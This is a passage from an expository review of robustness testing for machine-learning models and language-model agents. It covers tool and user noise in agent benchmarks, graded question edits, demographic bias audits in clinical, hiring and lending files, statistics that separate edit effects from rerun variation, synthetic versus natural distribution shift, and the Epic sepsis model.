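Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 20.8% of the original score across all three benchmarks. Failed tool calls lowered scores the most among the kinds of tool noise, and contradictory requests did so among the kinds of user noise. Vague requests had only a limited effect. Noise in the middle of a task usually lowered scores more than noise near the beginning or the end.

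These results don't contradict the Princeton team's high fault scores, because the tests differ in severity and purpose. Wang and colleagues took the kinds of noise from real logs but chose the wording for the harm it did, so their results, like those of any adversarial search, don't estimate how much accuracy an agent would lose to noise in ordinary use. The noise did transfer between models. They name o3 as an example of a reference agent, yet o3 lost only 13 points to tool noise on τ²-bench, the smallest loss of any model.

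Contradictory requests are also hard to score. If a customer asks for a refund and later asks to keep the booking, the original answer is correct only if the agent can work out which request counts. A sensible agent might ask, and whether it passes then depends on how the simulated customer replies.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios. Averages calculated from their table are more mixed. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, models with reasoning switched on lost 31% of their original score and the others lost 38%. On the search questions, models with reasoning switched on lost 22% and the others lost 18%. The two groups contain partly different models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

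### Graded edits with checks on meaning

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, varied the strength of edits to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. This can show how an agent gets from a harmless edit to a damaging one, which tuned noise reveals little about. A language model produced 5,673 edited questions, in seven families with five levels of strength each. Automatic checks tested whether the important numbers had survived. For most families, a language model also judged whether the edited text still implied the original, or whether any added material was irrelevant. The checks rejected 1,200 questions, leaving 4,473.

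For five of the families, the level depends on how many characters changed, so a "strong" edit is one that changes a lot of text, which may or may not make the question harder. Golsefid asked each model every unedited question three times and defined the collapse point as the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline. A second measure, stability, gives more weight to larger edits:

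Stability = Σ (correctᵢ × changeᵢ) / Σ changeᵢ

where correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and changeᵢ is the share of the text that the edit altered. The table gives baseline accuracy and then stability, both in percent.

| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
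| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models held up under every perturbation except conflicting instructions. Of the weaker models, Phi-4-mini was vulnerable to misspellings and GPT-4o mini to extra text, and their baseline scores did not show these weaknesses.

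All four models reached their collapse point under conflicting instructions. The mildest instructions suggested using another operation, and the strongest imitated commands from an administrator. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct throughout. That is reasonable if the added text comes from an untrusted document, but the right response is much less clear if the same person wrote both the question and the command to ignore it.

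In the seventh family, Golsefid made the questions unanswerable, so that the correct response was to say so. The models did this for 92% to 95% of questions with missing information, but three of the four did it for only 7% to 8% of questions with an impossible premise. The fourth, Phi-4-mini, did so for 47%. The instruction to give a final number in a fixed format may have discouraged refusals, although it didn't prevent them when information was missing. Similarly, an agent that calculates a debt ratio from a self-contradictory loan application could approve a loan on meaningless figures.

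Golsefid acknowledges that the checks rely on language models and that people should validate a sample of the models' judgments. Such checks can discard difficult questions along with invalid ones, as Dünkel and colleagues found with pictures.

### Paraphrases that change the task

The Princeton team's protocol removes formatting debris and rewordings shorter than ten characters, but it describes no check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. In a sample from a stronger setting, which the main results don't use, a customer's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably ask whether all three are checked, and might book the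 wrong number if it didn't.

The first change makes the task easier and the second makes it harder, so their effects on average accuracy can cancel out. Testers can catch many such changes by listing every fact that the correct decision depends on, then checking that each paraphrase contains all of them and adds none of the intermediate answers. Someone who hasn't seen the original should also solve a sample of the paraphrases. If they reach a different decision, the tester should drop the paraphrase or give it a new correct answer. Otmakhova and colleagues' caution about evaluating a model on a test it wrote applies here in part, because GPT-4o wrote the Princeton paraphrases and the smaller GPT-4o mini was one of the 15 models tested.

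### Clinical, hiring and lending files

Tests that edit the case itself most closely resemble the decisions that hospitals, employers and lenders make. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 versions of clinical cases. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, edited some cases to swap or remove the patient's gender or to change the style of the text. Other versions present a case as a conversation between a patient and a doctor. Language models and people answered three yes-or-no questions about treatment for each version. The models gave 28,800 answers, with three runs per question, and the people gave 7,200.

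The designers removed cases that involve gendered conditions, pregnancy or organs specific to one sex. This makes it more plausible, but not certain, that the right decision stays the same. The likelihood of many common diseases differs between men and women, so removing a patient's gender can take away evidence, much as removing laboratory tests did in the kidney-injury experiment.

Doctors may also react to a patient's tone, so it is useful to compare a model's answers with theirs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares clinicians with GPT-4o, DeepSeek, MedGemma, Llama and Qwen on cases like these, edited to remove the patient's gender or make the language more colourful. It measures accuracy and changes in the answers. If clinicians change their answers to the same cases about as often as a model does, the edit may have made the cases ambiguous.

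*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models with pairs of résumés, a method economists use to test employers. Most of the significant gaps favoured applicants with names common among Black Americans, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Only one model favoured names common among White Americans. Models that favoured names common among Black Americans also tended to favour women's names.

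Measuring gaps this small takes large samples. If 5% of decisions change between the two versions of a résumé, a tester needs about 12,000 independent pairs to bring the 95% margin of error down to 0.4 percentage points. With 1,500 pairs, the number of mortgage pairs in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the margin is 1.1 points. The two applications in each of the paper's pairs have the same credit score, income and other risk factors, but one has a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name, each from a list of 15. The paper draws incomes from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million at random. If the two draws are independent, some applications combine the lowest incomes with the largest loans, and any model should decline those whatever the name. Such pairs add to the sample size but can hardly reveal bias.

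A name can also suggest age or social class, so a result based on a few names may depend on which ones the tester picked. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and keeps the surname the same for the male and female versions within a racial group. It uses race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name suggests and makes no claim about any real applicant's identity.

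### Separating an edit from a rerun

When the lender swapped the application channel in model B, a single changed decision proved that the channel affected the decision. A language model might give different decisions when sent the same file twice, so a single change after a name swap doesn't prove that the name affected the decision. The tester has to run both versions several times.

Suppose the model approves a file with probability p before the edit and q after it. Then

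Chance that two runs of the unedited file disagree = 2p(1 − p)

Chance that two runs of the edited file disagree = 2q(1 − q)

Chance that an unedited and an edited run disagree = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The tester should subtract the average of the first two quantities from the third, which leaves exactly (p − q)². If p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, two runs of the original file disagree 50% of the time, two runs of the edited file disagree 18% of the time, and a run of one disagrees with a run of the other 50% of the time. The result is 50% − 34% = 16%, or 0.4². Subtracting only the first quantity can miss a large effect. Here it would give zero, although the edit raised the chance of approval by 40 points.

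The average of (p − q)² over many files measures how much the edit changes decisions in either direction, while the average of q − p measures the net change towards approval. The second average, which corresponds to the hiring gap, can be near zero if a name change helps some applicants and hurts as many others.

*Compared to What?* (2026) applies a permutation test to the MedPerturb edits. If an edit has no effect, the labels "edited" and "unedited" are interchangeable, so the test shuffles them among the answers to each case and counts how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three answers before the edit and three after, a single case allows only 20 ways to assign the labels, and a measure that ignores direction can't give a p-value below 10%. The test therefore pools the cases and shuffles the labels within each one 10,000 times. It also uses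 a stricter significance threshold, 0.05/12, to account for the number of tests.

For some models, exceeding run-to-run variation is a weak test of a perturbation's effect, because almost any change to the text could pass it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reruns a tool-calling benchmark with identical prompts and with reworded ones that request the same action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the paired standard deviation, which measures how much results on the same tasks vary, was 1.1 percentage points for reruns and 16 to 21 for rewordings. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the median for rewordings was about 58 times the figure for reruns.

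A tester who wants to attribute an effect to gender or race therefore needs a second comparison, with harmless rewordings that change about as much text. In *Compared to What?*, some effects were larger than run-to-run variation, but this comparison showed that general sensitivity to wording could explain them. Suppose a hospital finds that swapping a patient's gender changes 10% of a model's triage decisions, rerunning the same text changes 2%, and harmless rewordings change 9%. Nearly all of the apparent gender effect could then come from the model's sensitivity to wording. The hospital would still have a problem, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on phrasing, but removing gender from the records would probably do little to fix it. Testing 500 cases, with five runs each of the original, the gender swap and a harmless rewording, takes 7,500 answers from the model.

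## Whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones

A lender needs to know whether a model that handles a tester's edits will also handle changes nobody designed, such as applications from a new region. Changes made by editing existing data are called synthetic shifts, and those found in unedited data from another time, place, source or population are called natural shifts. Researchers test whether robustness carries over by scoring the same models on both kinds of shift. They have mostly used image classifiers, so how far the results apply to tabular loan data is partly a matter of judgment.

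### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a natural shift that they had tried to make as small as possible. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

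Every model lost accuracy on the new images. On CIFAR-10, a version of the widely used network VGG fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, although the 95% confidence interval from the original test was 92.5% to 93.5%. Cross-validation on the original images could not have revealed this drop, because every random split samples the same pool.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the change in error into three parts. With L_S for the error on the original test set, L_S′ for the error on the new one, and R_P and R_P′ for the expected errors on the populations behind them,

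L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − R_P) + (R_P − R_P′) + (R_P′ − L_S′)

Sampling error accounts for at most about 1 percentage point of the accuracy gap between the original and new tests, for 10,000 images at the 95% confidence level. If researchers had tuned their models to the original test images, later models should have lost some of their advantage on new images, because they had more opportunity for such tuning. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. That leaves a difference between the populations from which the original and new images were drawn. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

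| CIFAR-10 model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (probit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The best model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the weakest model in the table less than doubled. The probit scale in the last column converts accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, all four models lost almost the same amount. A tester who compares drops in percentage points may mistake high accuracy for robustness.

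### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure of robustness that accounts for standard accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost only 5.

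They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. They estimate β from 78 models that developers had trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy usually fall to 70%, and those with 90% accuracy to 80%. The two models in the example then have effective robustness of +5 and −4 points.

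Someone who expects exactly this shift should still choose the model that scores 76%. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy under the shift, and both should be positive. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet for one common network this training lowered accuracy under the shift by 8.5 points on average. The training reduced the network's standard accuracy so much that its accuracy under the shift also fell, even though it was higher than expected from its standard accuracy.

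### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, as well as artistic style changes and adversarial examples. The natural shifts came from seven sets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

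Effective robustness to the corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For robustness to adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. Other natural test sets led to similar conclusions. No single synthetic test consistently predicted natural robustness, although some did better than others. Adversarial robustness, for example, was most closely related to consistency between neighbouring video frames.

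The correlations may be low partly because there was little natural robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues highlight, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, and sampling error on a test of that size is about 1 point, which would weaken even a real correlation. But the small range also counts against the robustness methods, because many of them had produced large gains on synthetic tests. Only training on much more varied data helped across several natural shifts, though not in every case. For one model trained this way, accuracy on ImageNetV2 dropped by 7.5 points instead of the usual 8.6.

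ImageNetV2 is also an odd test of robustness to fog or blur, since its pictures are no foggier than the originals. The correlation of 0.24 is evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but a particular edit may still predict performance under a natural change that resembles it.

### Artificial and real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial image corruptions with the natural conditions that some of them imitate, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The researchers scored them on Cityscapes pictures with 15 artificial corruptions of medium strength, and on real photographs of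 similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

The correlation between the mean score on artificial corruptions and the score on real photographs was 0.759. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, so testers don't need to collect photographs of bad weather.

The 2025 study correlates raw scores without correcting for accuracy on unedited pictures, so its result need not contradict Taori and colleagues. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on ordinary pictures, 50, 60 and 70 in artificial snow, and 45, 55 and 65 in real snow. No model is more robust than the others, but the correlation between artificial and real snow is 1 because the models differ in general accuracy.

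A partial correlation removes the part that standard accuracy explains. If r_sn is the correlation between synthetic and natural scores, and r_sc and r_nc are their correlations with the score on clean pictures, then

r_sn·c = (r_sn − r_sc · r_nc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_nc²))

Scores under artificial and natural changes correlate at r_sn = 0.759. If both also correlate with ordinary test scores at 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for those scores is 0.13; if both do so at 0.60, it is 0.62. Artificial corruptions would add almost nothing to an ordinary test in the first case and a good deal in the second, so the correlation of 0.759 alone does not establish how much they add.

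### Whether a closer match predicts better

The results by type of weather allow a rough test of the idea that an edit predicts well when it resembles the natural cause.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Snow and brightness fit the idea. Night photographs have headlights, deep shadows and grain, which a tester can't reproduce by changing the brightness of a daytime photograph. Fog does not fit, because artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. The frost edit lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the scene, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may be moderately similar for models.

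An edit's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it predicts robustness to the natural change, and its appearance may be no better. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their artificial snow looks different from real snow to a human observer, yet it had the highest correlation of all. The edit needs to disturb the features that the model uses in the same way as the natural change does. To check this, the tester needs at least some of the natural examples that the edits were supposed to replace.

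The contrast between frost and fog may be partly due to chance. With 20 models, for instance, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.349 would run from about −0.11 to 0.69, and the interval for a correlation of 0.680 would run from about 0.34 to 0.86. The comparison also covers only a few pairs of conditions.

Taori and colleagues describe a case outside weather in which training on edited images did carry over to unedited ones. ImageNet-R contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects. Models trained with two methods that apply varied image transformations had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, far more than any gain they highlight on ImageNetV2. This is plausibly because both the transformations and the artworks change an object's surface while keeping its shape. If so, the edits helped because they shared this general property with the artworks, even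 though none of them made a photograph look like a sculpture.

A lender can apply the same reasoning to misread payslips. Deleting random characters from the income field may poorly imitate a scanner that confuses 3 with 8 or drops a decimal point. The lender could collect 200 real scanning errors, check which models fail on them, and keep the artificial edit whose results best match those failures.

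### Accuracy on the line

Testers would have little need for edited rows to choose between models if standard accuracy predicted accuracy under every natural shift. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's standard accuracy against its accuracy under a shift, both on the probit scale. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. R² below is the share of the variation in accuracy under the shift that the line accounts for.

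| Shift | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | Natural | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures from later years, worst region | Natural | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | Natural | 0.881 or 0.536, depending on pretraining |
| Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 | Synthetic | 0.990 |
| Random noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures | Synthetic | 0.93 |
| Random noise that is equal in all directions | Synthetic | 0.44 |

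The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so models usually lose accuracy under the shift. They keep the same order, though, and a few models with known results are enough to estimate how far another model's accuracy will fall. More training data of the same kind, a different architecture or longer training usually moved a model along the line but not off it.

The medical dataset Camelyon17 was a clear exception. Models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Much of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph the tissue.

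Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple model. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, each with spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces the class centres by a distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

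|Φ⁻¹(acc′) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale, acc is standard accuracy and acc′ is accuracy under the shift. The right-hand side is the most that a model can deviate from the line. It shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly irrelevant to any one classifier.

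Loan tables have far fewer dimensions than photographs. When α = γ, β = γσ and δ = 0.05, the bound keeps a classifier with 95% standard accuracy within about 0.1 points of 95% if there are 100,000 features, but allows anything from 78% to over 99% if there are 10. The model is too simple to describe real applicants, but it gives a reason not to assume that a regularity found in photographs holds for ten columns of credit data.

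The direction of the shift must also be unrelated to the classifier. This condition fails if, for example, a model uses the application channel as a shortcut and the mix of customers who apply online changes, because the data then shift in exactly the direction the model depends on.

### Benchmarks in which shortcuts keep working

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what the linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy proves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. If models rely on shortcuts that fail under distribution shift, some models with high standard accuracy should do badly on shifted data. They argue that this rarely happens because most benchmarks don't contain a shift that makes the shortcuts harmful.

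Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If a second hospital also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, the model will do well there too, and its results will lie on the line. But it would still miss undiagnosed patients, who don't have a tube yet.

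Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a distinction from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+, that makes the disagreement easier to follow. In a diversity shift, the test rows come from a part of the input space missing from the training data, but the same process produces the outcomes. In a correlation shift, shortcuts from the training data weaken or reverse. Accuracy on the line is good evidence about the many diversity shifts in which researchers have found it, but weak evidence about correlation shifts if the benchmarks contain hardly any.

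Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most leading datasets still have a line, and recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. However, a missing line doesn't prove that a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts. Random noise broke the line for CIFAR-10 without reversing any known shortcut, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

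A strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data can be an artefact of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one. Across 71,433 images from a hospital system that the models had not seen, the correlation was 0.86. They then searched for a large subset of these images with the lowest possible correlation. On the subset they found, which had 55,000 images (77% of the total), the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images.

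An invented case with 100 new patients shows how both can be true. Model C is better than model D on familiar data.

| | C is right | D is right |
|---|---|---|
| 77 patients in the subset | 60 | 64 |
| 23 other patients | 20 | 10 |
| **All 100** | 80 | 74 |

C wins overall because of its large lead among the 23 patients, but most patients would be slightly better off with D.

A search for a bad subset will tend to find one that looks worse than it is. To guard against this, the team used some models to choose the images and different ones to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had only a weak one, so neither chance nor difficulty alone explains the result. Because the images stayed the same, the check doesn't show whether the result holds for new patients. A negative correlation also gives only the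 direction of the difference, and the accuracy lost on the subset might be small. The subsets varied widely in size between benchmarks. In one dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 6% of the test images.

### When edited rows add information

An edited test must meet two conditions to be a better guide to natural shifts than a standard score. Models' results on the edited rows must differ from what their standard accuracy predicts, and those differences must also appear in natural data. Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 fails the first condition almost completely. Standard accuracy predicts accuracy under fog with an R² of 0.990, so the fog test adds almost no information. Random noise meets the first condition, since its R² is only 0.44, but Taori and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that an average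 over such corruptions meets the second.

Edits that break a shortcut are more likely than general corruption of the input to predict robustness to natural changes. In the earlier loan example, models A and B tied on held-out rows, so a line based on standard scores would have predicted similar results in production, where A did much better. Swapping the application channel separated the models because it caused a correlation shift in the same direction as the one that occurred when the lender opened its online form to everyone. Testers choosing between models therefore have most to gain from edits that target a suspected shortcut.

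Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without the correct answers can't easily replace such edits. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when the groups in the data have strong shortcuts. When the benchmark divided the same kind of images by object category, so that the groups had no strong shortcuts, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A lender waiting years for repayment records might want to use these methods, but they would be least reliable on data with strong shortcuts, where the lender most needs them.

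### Natural changes in what users ask

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured natural shifts in real requests to language models. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They built 192 pairs of datasets in which the training and test prompts came from different months, groups of users or places. They fine-tuned three small open models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

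In each pair, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the test month or came from the test group or place. Both answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Similarity in the table is the MAUVE score, which measures how alike two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

| What changed | Pairs | Similarity | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
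|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as an average loss of 73%. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost, however narrowly, not a drop in accuracy. For changes over time, the models lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, where 50% would mean no difference.

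The three rows are not directly comparable. The oracle for a later month was also trained on earlier months, so its training data overlapped with that of the model it was compared with, which probably made the gap smaller. For user groups and places, the training sets came from separate groups, which may be why user groups had nearly the highest losses even though their prompts were the most similar. The oracle was also trained on the answers its own group had received from OpenAI's models, so some of its wins could reflect a style of answer that GPT-4o favors. The study was restricted to English, but one of its sample prompts from Paris is in French, so language may account for part of the effect of place.

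LENS did not include edited prompts, so it can't show whether a perturbation score would have predicted the losses. It does show which changes an editing program would have to imitate. In a small manual review, Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts were longer and had more formatting requirements, and that heavy users tended to reuse the same template. The usual edits, typos and paraphrases of old prompts, don't produce these changes. Søgaard and colleagues also found that newly collected text exposed losses that random splits of old text did not. A refund agent that handles every misspelling in a test may still have trouble when customers start pasting in long complaints written by another language model.

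### Training on the test's own edits

Once a perturbation test is public, developers can train on its edits. Suppose a developer applies an edit T to some of the training rows, so that edited rows make up a share λ of the total. Training then aims to minimise

(1 − λ) · R_P(f) + λ · R_{P_T}(f)

where P_T is the population of edited cases. The edited test has become an ordinary held-out test for part of the training population. A high score is now good evidence that the model handles that edit, but the formula contains no term for any other change.

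What the model learns depends on the edit. If the developer adds rows with dates written as "2025-01-15", the model may learn that format and still misread "15 Jan 25". Swapping the application channel can teach it something more general. If the developer adds one swapped copy of every row in the lender's records, the channel matches the outcome in exactly half of the rows, so it no longer predicts anything. A model trained on these rows is unlikely to rely on the channel, so later changes in who applies online should do it little harm. It could still use the hour of application as a shortcut, because the swap didn't change that column.

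Taori and colleagues found that image models' scores on blurred or brightened pictures were among the better synthetic predictors of performance on new datasets, but models trained on blur or brightness had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. One explanation is that the ability to handle blur reflects some broader quality in models that have never trained on it, but training on blur raises the score directly, so the score no longer reflects that quality.

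Choosing test examples by one model's mistakes causes a related distortion. ImageNet-A contains only natural images that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the apparent difficulty was specific to the model used to select the images. A tester who keeps only the edits that caused errors in last year's loan model can expect similarly rapid gains from this year's model, even if it makes no better decisions on real applications.

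A tester can detect narrow training by keeping some edits secret. Suppose that 20% of a model's decisions flip under both a published set of typing errors and an unpublished set of the same kind. After retraining, the rate is 4% on the published set and 17% on the unpublished one. The 3-point drop on the unpublished set is the better estimate of the model's improvement on typing errors in general, because the model could be trained on the published errors. Even the unpublished set reflects the tester's idea of how people mistype, so the lender should also compare the old and new models on a sample of real applications with typing errors.

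## What observation of deployed systems shows about noisy inputs

A real application with a typing error often has other faults too, such as a blank field or a payslip photographed in bad light. Most perturbation tests make one change to a clean row, so the edited rows lack the combinations of faults often found in the inputs a deployed system receives.

| Production inputs | Typical edited rows |
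|---|---|
| One case has several faults, such as a misspelled employer, a blank field and a smudged payslip. | Each row has one fault. |
| Some kinds of case have more faults. Self-employed applicants, for example, often have no payslip. | The tester applies the fault to every base row or to a random share. |
| A missing value can carry information. A doctor who isn't worried about a patient may not order a blood test. | A program deletes a value that someone had a reason to record. |
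| A supplier starts sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, and every row changes overnight without a new label. | The tester converts the figure and labels the unit correctly. |
| Users leave out facts because they don't know that they matter. | A rewording is supposed to keep all the facts. |
| People adapt. Applicants who learn of a limit on debt payments ask for a slightly smaller loan. | Nobody reacts to the test. |

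The second difference alone can make a flip rate or an accuracy drop misleading. Suppose that 90% of applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed. Deleting the payslip figure lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points on salaried applicants and 20 points on the self-employed. A tester who deletes it from every row measures an average loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points. But if only self-employed applicants lack payslips in production, the loss on real applications without a payslip is 20 points.

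### Two faults in one application

The effects of two edits tested separately may not predict their combined effect. Suppose a loan model can read an applicant's income from the form or a scanned payslip, and uses one if the other fails. The lender measures the following accuracies.

| | Payslip readable | Payslip smudged |
|---|---|---|
| **Income on the form** | 95% | 94% |
| **Income missing from the form** | 94% | 55% |

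Each fault alone costs 1 point, so adding the losses predicts 93% when both occur. The actual figure is 55%, because the model has no income to read. The gap between the two is the interaction:

Interaction = a₁₂ − a₁ − a₂ + a₀ = 55 − 94 − 94 + 95 = −38 points

where a₀ is the accuracy without edits, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies after one edit, and a₁₂ is the accuracy after both. An interaction can also be positive. If two edits break the same decisions, for instance, their joint loss is smaller than the sum.

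How much this matters depends on how often both faults occur in the same application. Suppose each one affects 10% of applications. If they occur independently, 1% of applications have both, and the model's overall accuracy is 94.4%. If the same hurried applicants always make both mistakes, accuracy is 91%. Each fault is equally frequent in both cases, so a lender that counts faults column by column can't tell which case it has.

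Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten edits form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. A lender can instead find which faults most often occur together in its own applications and test those pairs.

### The Epic sepsis score

The best-known field evidence on a hospital score concerns a sepsis model sold by Epic, an electronic health records vendor. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

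The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alarm threshold of 6, it raised alarms in 18% of hospitalisations (6,971) and missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Of the hospitalisations with alarms, 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis and timed its onset. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes and timed the onset by the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that arrived after a doctor had already acted. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition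 wasn't the one that matters to patients.

A perturbation test could have found part of the problem in advance. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a tester could have deleted antibiotic orders from the records and measured how far the scores fell. A large fall would have suggested that the model was detecting doctors' suspicions. Editing the inputs would not have corrected the definition of sepsis, however, because an edited row keeps the base row's label, including any error introduced by billing codes.

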